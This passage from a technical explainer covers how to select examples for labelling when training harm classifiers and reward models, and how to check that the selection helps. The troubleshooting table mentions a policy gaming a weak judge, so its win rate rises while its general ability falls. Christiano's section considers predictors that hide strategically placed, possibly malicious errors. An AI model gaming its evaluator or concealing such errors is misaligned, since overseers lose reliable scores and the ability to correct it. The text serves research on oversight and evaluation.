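| Anything undesired | 3.4% | 40.5% | 200 | 2,400 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 90 | 1,500 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 | 110 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 | 40 |

The model trained on selected texts improved more in every category. This is good evidence that selection helps with rare content, although it doesn't show how much each of the three rules contributed. The size of the gain is also uncertain for the rarest categories. The validation set contained about 5,500 texts from real traffic, and if these were a random sample, only about two would contain threatening hate.

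Selection made every category 10 to 22 times more common, but the rarest ones were still rare. For some of these, Markov and colleagues showed GPT-3 a few real examples and asked for more, and people again labelled the results. When the researchers instead added a large amount of synthetic text without human labelling, assuming that each text matched its prompt, the classifier got worse.

The three rules also differ in the mistakes they can expose. An early version of the classifier confidently rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, and later testing showed that a "#" symbol raised the hate score. Picking high-scoring texts tends to show labellers false alarms like these. Only the random picks can include a harmful text that scores near zero, and they find such texts no faster than random labelling would. Staff therefore tried to find inputs that the classifier got wrong before each release,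 which is known as *red-teaming*.

### Google's ads-safety study

A language model can now start the search with no labelled examples at all. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), two Google employees describe a method for training classifiers of unsafe ads, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of the ads on Google's systems. It works in rounds:

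1. A language model reads a description of clickbait, sometimes with a few examples, and labels a large set of ads.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the ads labelled "clickbait" and, separately, those labelled "benign". Where a group of each kind overlaps, the model is probably confused.
3. Within each overlap, the method finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels. If there are too many for the experts, it favours pairs that cover more of the pool.
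4. Experts label both ads in each pair.
5. A random part of the expert labels goes into fine-tuning the model and the rest into evaluating it. The new model then relabels the ads.

The rounds stop when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving. Krause and Chang measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

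Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two people each call 95% of ads benign at random. They would agree on 90.5% of ads, but their kappa would be 0. If they agreed on 95%, their kappa would be 0.47.

The experiment used two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model and two tasks, one easier than the other. The baseline models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The others trained on about 400 expert labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, with another 250 and 150 for evaluation. The table shows kappa between each model and the experts:

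| Model size | Task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved a lot, while the smaller one only matched its baseline. On the harder task that baseline was barely better than chance, so matching it with fewer labels is a small achievement. The number of training labels fell by a factor of 250 to 400. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models in Google's own systems, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

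The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from selection, because the labels were also better. The crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang say their method reliably beats crowd labels only if label quality is above 0.8. The evaluation ads also came from the same selection process, which favours confusing cases, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary ads.

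A fair baseline would be to have the same experts label ads drawn at random from those the first model flagged. If that worked equally well, the developer could skip the clustering and pairing. Expert labels on purely random ads would be too easy a baseline to beat, since 650 such ads would contain about six clickbait ads at most.

A classifier needs context to detect some harms. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) deal with ads that are offensive only next to a particular search query. A classifier cannot detect this from the ad alone. Chatbot responses have the same problem, because advice to double a dose may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so the selector should score each response together with its prompt.

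### Christiano's problem

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano asks whether a predictor could be used to find its own unknown errors. He imagines a system that predicts how a human would answer questions. It answers 100,000 questions a day, and a person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. The aim is to choose the person's questions so that there are as few bad days as possible.

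Christiano measures errors by *log loss*, the number of bits of surprise at the person's real answer. An answer that the system gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and one that it gave one eighth costs three. He makes three main assumptions:

- Some good-enough predictor exists whose answers are always acceptable.
- Over any sequence of questions, the system's total loss is at most 10 bits ($R$) more than the good-enough predictor's.
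- If the system's expected loss over a day's questions is within one bit of the good-enough predictor's, the day is good.

Choosing questions at random works very badly. On a bad day the system's excess loss totals at least one bit across 100,000 questions, so a random question reveals at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The total information revealed can't exceed 10 bits, so there can be at most $N \cdot R$, or one million, bad days, which is about 2,700 years.

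Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, or $\min\{2^R, N\}$. In the worst case, the system starts with about 1,000 equally likely models, each with one odd prediction that no other model shares, so each label can test only one model. He would be happy with any limit that doesn't depend on $N$, because the number of questions could then grow without raising that limit.

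A form of query by committee could do this if the system kept an explicit list of models and at least a thousandth of the weight was on good ones. Each day the person would answer the question the models disagreed on most, and there would be at most 1,000 bad days. But a neural network has no such list to inspect, which is what Christiano means by "opaque".

He considers having the system predict which questions it will answer badly and send those to the person. If it does answer one badly, the label corrects a real mistake. If it answers well but would have failed on another question, its prediction was wrong, and it can learn from that instead, though perhaps exponentially more slowly.

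It is hard to define a bad answer. If a person picks a number between 1 and 1,000 at random, even a perfect predictor has a loss of about ten bits, so a system looking for its largest losses would keep choosing such questions. The relevant measure is the gap between the system's loss and that of a good-enough predictor, but nobody has such a predictor to compare with. This is again the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but Christiano wants a guarantee that holds even if the errors are adversarial, which an ensemble can't give.

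The companion post, *Active learning for opaque predictors*, explains the concern about adversarial errors. Suppose the system gives a 50% probability to a hypothesis that agrees with the right one except in a few strategically chosen situations. One label in any of those situations would rule it out and leave the system with almost nothing to learn. But if only one of each day's 100,000 questions exposed the difference, labelling one random question a day would take about 270 years on average to find it.

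#### Errors in questions nobody asks

In the harder version, the questions form a tree. In Christiano's example, a person wants to know how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits. The person asks the system how many of them begin with 10. To answer, the system predicts what a person would say after asking how many begin with 100 and how many begin with 101, and so on. The tree has one question for each string of up to 100 bits, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ questions.

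An error on a question can do damage even if nobody asks that question. If the system would give an absurdly high count for primes beginning with 100100, and can predict that it would, the error passes up the tree to the final answer. A limit on bad days is useless here if it grows with the number of questions. Christiano says this version of the problem is harder even to state precisely, and acknowledges that the whole problem may be impossible.

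*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a reply to Christiano, simplifies the problem to a known number of separate predictors, one of them good and the others possibly malicious. A comment on that scheme describes a search for the source of a disagreement between predictors, which works if the disagreement affects the final answer and every question in the tree is safe to ask a person. The search starts with the top question. If two predictors give different totals but agree on how a person would split up the question, they must disagree about one of the parts, so the search moves to that part and repeats. In the prime example, it would reach the source after at most 100 levels. But it needs separate predictors to compare, so it doesn't solve the problem of opacity.

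#### Asking for help when unsure

Other work lets the system ask a person whenever it is unsure, rather than once a day. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a learner that consults a set of models, called experts. If every expert with a good record gives nearly the same probability, the learner uses it. Otherwise it answers "don't know", gets the answer from a person and uses that to score the experts. Guarantees for this kind of learner are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or linear predictors.

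Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a more general result for a system that imitates a person in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The system deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the person for help with the remaining probability. If its estimates for the two possible actions are 0.5 and 0.2, it asks 30% of the time. They prove a limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge, and the system asks less and less often. However, this learner is Bayesian, so it works with an explicit set of hypotheses.

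*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) measures success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. With a 99.9% chance at each step, a system survives 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. The system aims to do nearly as well as its human mentor while asking for help at a rate that falls to zero. This approach suits a system that can stop before a risky step, but Christiano's system gives 100,000 answers a day and has one chance to ask. None of these results shows how to find the dangerous question with an ordinary neural network.

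### Known and unknown harms

Once someone has seen an example of the harm, a developer can search for similar ones. *SIMILAR* (2021) sets aside a few known examples of a rare class and chooses the batch that shares the most information with them. When the pool is very large, *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) saves computation by considering only the nearest neighbours of labelled examples.

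Searching outward from known examples works best if the examples resemble one another. In the similarity-search experiments, the search worked much better for "monster truck" and "blackberry" than for "electric blue" and "meal", whose examples were scattered across the pool. Bad advice may be more scattered than threats because it can be about anything. To find a scattered harm, a developer should begin with examples on many topics.

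None of these methods would find the flawed code in the company's pool, because no one has an example of it and the classifier rates it as safe. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) proposes looking for such confident mistakes by grouping examples with similar features and confidence scores, then having people label a few from each group. A *bandit* algorithm requests more labels for the groups where mistakes turn up while still trying the others.

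Grouping doesn't necessarily make the first discovery faster. Suppose the company sorts its million responses into 500 equal groups, and all 100 pieces of flawed code fall into one of them. Labelling four responses from each group takes 2,000 labels and has a 19% chance of finding any flawed code, compared with 18% for labelling 2,000 responses at random. Grouping helps more after the first find, because 5% of that group is flawed and the next 100 labels there should yield about five more examples. If the features are good enough to put all the flawed code in a group of 200, labelling four responses from that group has a 94% chance of finding some.

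Finding a mistake in a group doesn't prove that the classifier has a blind spot there. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) points out that some errors are to be expected whenever confidence is below 100%. If the classifier is 99% sure that each of 200 responses is safe, we would expect about two to be harmful, so finding ten would suggest a blind spot.

People can also look for unknown harms directly, as OpenAI's red-teamers did. They don't depend on the classifier's scores or on the features, and they can write prompts that no user has sent yet. Their findings are little help in estimating how common a harm is, so the company would still need to label a random sample for that.

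Labellers may also see a harm and have no way to report it. *Active Data Discovery* (2022) distinguishes confident mistakes about known classes from examples of classes that nobody has listed. If the company's instructions mention only abuse and medical advice, a labeller may mark flawed code as harmless, and the classifier will then learn from that mistake. The form should have a "something else is wrong" option with space to explain, and someone should read the explanations every round.

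Once people have found a few examples of a new harm, the company can use them to search for similar cases, and may be able to start catching others before the next training run. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that retrieves relevant examples and gives them to a language model along with the new ad. They report that this lets Google enforce its rules against a new kind of violation within days.

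## Checking whether selection is helping

A company that lets a model choose which comparisons to label can only find out how well randomly chosen ones would have worked if it plans for this before labelling starts. It needs test comparisons that no selector chose and a second model trained on random comparisons, and it has to score both models at several points as labelling proceeds.

### A random test set

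Before the selector makes any choices, the company should draw some comparisons at random, have people label them, and keep them out of training. Comparisons that the selector chose make a poor test. Suppose a reward model predicts 90% of people's choices correctly on clear-cut pairs and 60% on close ones, and each kind makes up half of the pool. Its accuracy is 75% over the pool, but if close pairs make up 90% of the labelled set, its accuracy on pairs with that mix is 63%.

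Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured this error in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification* by simulating the first hours of a labelling project. A simulated expert labelled up to 200 Amazon reviews in batches of ten, and a simple classifier retrained after each batch. They ran the simulation 100 times on each of four yes-or-no tasks. They estimated the classifier's F1 score by cross-validation on the expert's labels, repeatedly training on most of the labels and testing on the rest, and used its F1 score on 10,000 other reviews as the true score. F1 combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of real "yes" cases that the classifier finds.

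| Task | Share of "yes" | True F1, random | True F1, uncertainty sampling | Error in the estimate with uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase? | 78% | 0.881 | 0.889 | More than 0.1 too low |
| Five stars? | 62% | 0.814 | 0.826 | More than 0.1 too low |
| Book? | 25% | 0.829 | 0.912 | More than 0.1 too low |
| Film or TV? | 6% | 0.258 | 0.667 | Too high |

Uncertainty sampling gave the better classifier every time, but its score estimates were badly wrong. On the book task, the estimate was below 0.82, lower than the true score with random selection. A developer who had only the estimates would probably have dropped the better method. Levonian and colleagues also worry that an expert who sees such a low score will decide the task is infeasible.

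For the rarest class, the estimates were too high instead. Levonian and colleagues cite one explanation, that this happens when the labelled examples lie far from the best boundary, as they may when the selector is weak. The mix of classes may also contribute, because uncertainty sampling finds extra film reviews and F1 tends to rise with the share of "yes" cases. Because the direction of the error depends on the task, a developer cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

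Picking two of every ten examples at random and computing the score only on those takes fewer labels than a separate test set. In simulations by Levonian and colleagues, this made the estimates less biased but noisier. With 200 labels, 40 are random, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 40 examples has a margin of error of about 12 points.

Even a proper test set has to be fairly large to detect a small gain. If two reward models make different predictions on 15% of comparisons, a test set of 500 measures the difference in their accuracy to within about 3.4 points, and a set of 2,000 to within about 1.7. Training more models does not reduce this error, because they are all scored on the same test comparisons. A company that can collect only 2,000 labels in total could have a strong judge label a large test set and people label a smaller one. If selection runs inside a training loop, the test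 set also needs fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses.

### A random arm with everything else equal

The random arm should have the same number of labels, first batch, training method and tuning effort as the selected arm. It should also have the same tools. In Levonian and colleagues' film task, uncertainty sampling beat random choice by 0.41. They then let the simulated expert search for words such as "actress" or "TV shows" whenever fewer than a quarter of the labels were "yes". With keyword search, random choice reached 0.595 and uncertainty sampling 0.719, so the gap fell to 0.12. The search could have provided about 70% of the apparent benefit of selection.

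Both arms should use the same set of random seeds, because some starting points are luckier than others. Here are invented accuracies from three pairs of runs:

| Seed | Random | Selected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 0.8 |

Results in each arm vary by more than four points between seeds, so the gap between the two averages is only half its standard error, and comparing them would not reveal a difference. The differences within each pair vary much less, and their average is more than ten times its standard error.

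A random arm wastes fewer labels than it seems to, because the company can add its labels to the final training set. If one chosen label is worth 1.5 random ones, 500 random labels are worth about 333 chosen ones, so the company loses the equivalent of about 167 chosen labels by running the control. A company that already has a few thousand labelled comparisons can rehearse the experiment without collecting new labels, by hiding the existing ones and revealing them as each arm selects them.

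### The difference at each number of labels

The company should plot the gap between the arms after every batch. These invented accuracies show what a final score can hide:

| Labels | Random | Selected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| 500 | 66% | 65% | −1 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 71% | +1 |
| 2,000 | 73% | 73% | 0 |

The methods are tied at 2,000 labels, but a project that ran out of money at 200 labels would have scored five points lower with the selector than without it.

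The same figures also show how many labels selection saves. Interpolating between the rows, we find that the selected arm needs about 350 labels to reach 60%, whereas the random arm needs 200. To reach 71%, the selected arm needs 1,000 labels and the random arm about 1,330. Once the curve has flattened, a single point of accuracy can therefore represent hundreds of labels, and at the very end even a large saving in labels adds almost no accuracy.

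### How often selection wins

Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, ran the comparison on a large scale. They used five datasets of film reviews, news, medical abstracts and encyclopedia articles. Six of their seven classifiers combined a fixed text representation with a simple model, and the seventh was RoBERTa, fine-tuned as a whole. They compared four acquisition rules with random choice, using batches of 200 or 500, and ran each of the 350 combinations three times. Each run started with one random batch and continued to 5,000 labels. They measured the gain as a percentage of the random arm's F1 score:

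$$\delta = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{selected}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{random}}}$$

| Results included | Share of results worse than random | Average $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| All four rules, all classifiers | 51.8% | −0.74% |
| Margin | 38.5% | −0.25% |
| REAL, which picks texts whose predicted class differs from that of most of their cluster | 43.1% | −0.34% |
| CAL, which picks texts whose predictions differ most from their neighbours' | 55.6% | −1.07% |
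| DAL, which picks texts least like the labelled ones | 70.1% | −1.29% |
| All four rules, fine-tuned RoBERTa only | 7.7% | +1.01% |

Two equally good methods would each lose about half the time, so the 51.8% loss rate alone is not evidence of harm. The sizes of the gains and losses are more worrying. When selection did at least as well as random choice, it was ahead by 0.89% on average. The overall average was −0.74%, so selection must have been behind by about 2.3% on average in the other cases. Ghose and Nguyen therefore advise against assuming that a selector left on permanently is harmless. The results varied most when there were few labels, and by 5,000 labels all the methods were close to random choice.

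Ghose and Nguyen found that the gain from active learning depended more on the classifier than on the acquisition rule. In their statistical model for predicting the gain, the choice of classifier had an importance of 0.63 and the choice of rule 0.42. Fine-tuned RoBERTa was the only classifier that benefited consistently. Ghose and Nguyen suggest that a network trained end to end is better at selecting informative texts, but they can't rule out an effect of RoBERTa's particular pretraining.

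This good result applies only after at least 200 randomly chosen examples have been labeled. In Guo and colleagues' tests with RoBERTa-base, selecting by entropy did far worse than random choice at 32 to 128 labels. Cold start could explain the difference, although the selection rules and datasets also differed. Ghose and Nguyen did not test large language models or preference comparisons.

The published gains for REAL, CAL and DAL have been reproduced in the original set-ups, but they often disappear with another dataset or classifier. A developer cannot predict from unlabelled data whether the gains will carry over, which is the main reason to run a random arm.

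Some of the published set-ups also had the hidden advantage of tuning the classifier on a separate labelled set larger than a whole batch of chosen examples. A real project would have to pay for those labels, so it should count them in the budget.

On images, Ji, Kaestner and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness is the Root of All Evil*, found that selection usually won, but that the best rule changed with details that few developers would think to check. They compared seven rules with random choice on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, normally starting with 1,000 labels and adding 2,000 at a time. Each rule received a penalty equal to the share of statistically significant defeats it suffered, averaged over its rivals and over the different numbers of labels. A penalty of zero is best. These are some of the changes on CIFAR-10:

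| What changed | Rule | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random first batch | LLOSS, which predicts the loss on each example | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Exactly repeatable calculations in place of ordinary ones | BADGE | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| An RTX 3090 graphics card in place of an A-100 | BADGE | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Batches of 4,000 in place of 1,000 | BALD | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A different graphics card should not make a rule worse, so three trials per comparison were probably too few to give a stable ranking. At the threshold used, a rule compared with seven equally good rivals would receive a penalty of about 0.04 by chance, so many of the small differences near the top of the rankings are no larger than chance could produce. Random choice still came last overall by a wide margin. A developer can therefore trust the finding that selection helped on these images much more than any claim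 about which rule is best.

Ji and colleagues recommend running every method on the same combinations of first batch and starting weights, for example three of each, which gives nine runs per method. They also advise using one model of graphics card throughout. They recommend switching to exactly repeatable calculations, which are slower, if the difference between two methods is smaller than the variation that ordinary calculations cause between otherwise identical runs.

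### Finding the fault

When the selected arm is level or behind, the examples it chose usually suggest why:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A batch contains many versions of one question | The selector scores each example as if it were the only one | Remove near-duplicates, and lower the scores of prompts close to those already in the batch |
| People split evenly over the chosen pairs | The selector confuses disagreement with ignorance | Select by differences between models, and allow "tie" as an answer |
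| People agree, but the model still gets the pairs wrong after training on them | The model cannot learn these examples | Limit their share of each batch, or use better features or a larger model |
| Some topics have almost no labels | The selector is confident about them, perhaps wrongly | Pick part of each batch at random, and set a minimum for each topic |
| The judge's scores rise while general ability falls | The policy is exploiting a weak judge | Test general ability alongside the win rate, and change the judge or stop training |
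| The arms stay level, and none of the above applies | The selector's uncertainty may not track its errors | Measure the correlation between the two on random comparisons |

The fifth problem is easy to miss because the win rate still looks good, as it did in the collapse Oh and colleagues reported.

Predictions stay near 0.5 in both the second and third problems, so the selector can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the company can have three people label 50 of the selected pairs. If people are choosing at random, all three will agree on only about a quarter of the pairs. If all three agree on most of the pairs, the model is failing to learn a preference that people share.

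### Examples the model cannot learn

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, traced one large failure of active learning to unlearnable examples. They tested eight acquisition rules with five models on four datasets of questions about photographs, and no rule reliably beat random choice. Starting with more randomly chosen labels didn't solve the problem, even when they covered half of the pool.

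To find out why, they used *dataset maps*. While a model trains, it goes through the same examples several times. A dataset map records the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after each pass, then plots every example by the average of those probabilities and by how much they vary. Here is how three preference comparisons might look (figures invented):

| Comparison | Probability of people's choice after each pass | Average | Standard deviation |
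|---|---|---|---|
| A polite reply and a rude one | 0.80, 0.92, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Two explanations of a mortgage | 0.30, 0.75, 0.45, 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| A real citation and an invented one | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The model has learned the first comparison and is still learning the second. It makes no progress on the third, because its features don't show whether a citation is real. With only two possible answers, the probability for such an example stays near 0.5, in the range that uncertainty sampling selects from. In the photograph datasets, which had up to about 3,000 possible answers, the probability stayed near zero.

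Between 25% and 30% of the examples in Karamcheti and colleagues' maps had a low average and little variation. Mislabelled examples can look like this too, but there were too few of them to explain a share this large. The team inspected 100 random hard examples from each of the two largest datasets, and all of them belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some questions required reading text in the photograph or knowing what a symbol meant. Others had several right answers or needed more steps of reasoning than the models could manage. Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups *collective outliers*, because their members resemble one another and don't stand out individually.

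All the types of rule favored the impossible questions. Uncertainty sampling picked them because the models never became confident about them. BALD is meant to ignore noise, but it picked them too because the models' predictions for them varied. Coreset picked them because they looked different from the rest of the pool. The rules used much of their early budget on these questions and turned to easier ones only when those ran short, whereas random choice picked easy and hard questions in proportion to their share of the pool from the start.

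When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the worst half of the pool, judged by the product of average and variation, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice. The benefit was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still at 10%. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but a developer can't copy the procedure because the researchers built the maps from labels for the entire pool. As a practical version for future work, they suggest training a classifier on the examples labelled so far to recognise which others the model could learn.

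For chatbot feedback, the company should keep such comparisons in the test set, where they show what the current model cannot do, and have people label only a limited number of them for training. Deleting them altogether would be a mistake, because invented citations do harm and a later reward model may be able to detect them.

### Reweighting the chosen examples

A developer who knows how likely the selector was to choose each example can correct for the resulting bias. Suppose 90% of a pool is easy and 10% is hard, and a model is wrong on 5% of the easy examples and 40% of the hard ones. Its true error is 8.5%. If half of the examples selected for labelling are hard, the measured error is 22.5%. Weighting each easy example by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each hard one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 brings the average back to 8.5%.

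The calculation is harder in active learning because the selector changes as it learns and never picks the same example twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that allow for both. If the pool starts with $N$ examples and people label $M$ of them, the weight of the $m$-th one chosen is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

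where $q_m$ is the probability with which the selector chose that example at that moment. There were $N-m+1$ examples left, so the fraction inside the brackets is the chance of picking this one at random divided by its actual chance. If the two are equal, the weight is 1. The factor in front reduces the correction as people label more of the pool, and removes it once they have labelled everything. It also makes the average weight 1 at every position, so early choices don't count for more than late ones.

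When 2,000 of 50,000 comparisons are labeled, the first comparison selected gets a weight of 0.14 if it was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and 1.96 if it was half as likely.

The correction works fully only if every remaining example has some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the 100 best-scoring examples gives the others no chance. If the rule never selects from a group, the corrected error is too low by exactly that group's contribution. Farquhar and colleagues propose introducing chance by either turning the scores into probabilities or sometimes picking at random instead of taking the top example.

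The second option adds little when 10% of picks are random. The first pick then has a weight of about 9.6 if it was random and about 0.04 if it was the top-scoring example. With 2,000 labels, nearly all the weight falls on the 200 random ones, so the estimate is hardly better than one that uses only those 200. Turning scores into probabilities spreads the weight more evenly.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights removed the bias from estimates of a fixed model's error. Training with the weights also improved linear regression, but it made neural networks slightly worse or left them unchanged on small images of digits and clothes.

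A neural network can fit its training examples too closely, which makes its error look lower than it really is. Selecting hard examples makes the error look higher. The two biases partly cancel, and the weights that correct for selection remove only the second. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) gives the same explanation for why correcting for selection does not improve the model when overfitting is substantial.

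Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights mainly for evaluation, where overfitting is no longer a factor, and for training simple models. A linear reward model with thousands of features doesn't count as simple when it has only a few hundred labels. The weights matter more when classes are very unequal in size, so they are useful for measuring a rare harm after a search that favoured suspicious responses.

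Even after reweighting, a chosen sample differs from a random one in its level of detail, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out. A region that the selector avoided may contain three heavily weighted examples where a random sample would have had sixty. Their weighted average is right over many repetitions, but a new model has only three examples from that region to learn from. Levonian and colleagues tried a selection method with this kind of correction built in. With up to 200 labels, it produced classifiers no better than those from random selection, and its performance estimates were worse.

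### Whether the saving is worth the cost

Selection can save labels and still lose money. It pays if

$$S \times c > C + W$$

where $S$ is the number of labels saved at the accuracy the company needs, $c$ is the cost of each label, $C$ is the added computing and $W$ is the cost of waiting while the model retrains and scores the pool.

Two invented projects would each need 2,000 labels with random choice and 1,500 with selection. At 100 labels per batch, selection takes 14 rounds of scoring after the first random batch. Each round costs $4 in computing and takes 15 minutes, while an engineer paid $80 an hour waits. In the second project, ten doctors paid $120 an hour each also wait.

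| | Cheap labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per label | $0.20 | $40 |
| Value of 500 saved labels | $100 | $20,000 |
| Added computing | $56 | $56 |
| Added waiting | $280 | $4,480 |
| Result | Loss of $236 | Gain of $15,464 |

The first company should label 2,000 random comparisons, because at these costs selection would have to save 1,680 of them to break even. The second company would break even by saving 114 comparisons. It could gain more by giving the doctors other work between rounds or by using larger batches, since the doctors' waiting time makes up nearly all of its added cost.

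The calculation should include computing overhead in dollars rather than as a ratio, such as the 20.2-fold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured. A company building its first selector should also include the cost of its engineers' time, which could easily exceed everything else in the table.

$S$ is the least certain number. The company should estimate it from the gap between the two arms and use the low end of the plausible range. If that range runs from 50 to 900 labels, the second project could still lose money. The company could cheaply narrow a range that wide with another pair of runs on comparisons that people have already labelled.
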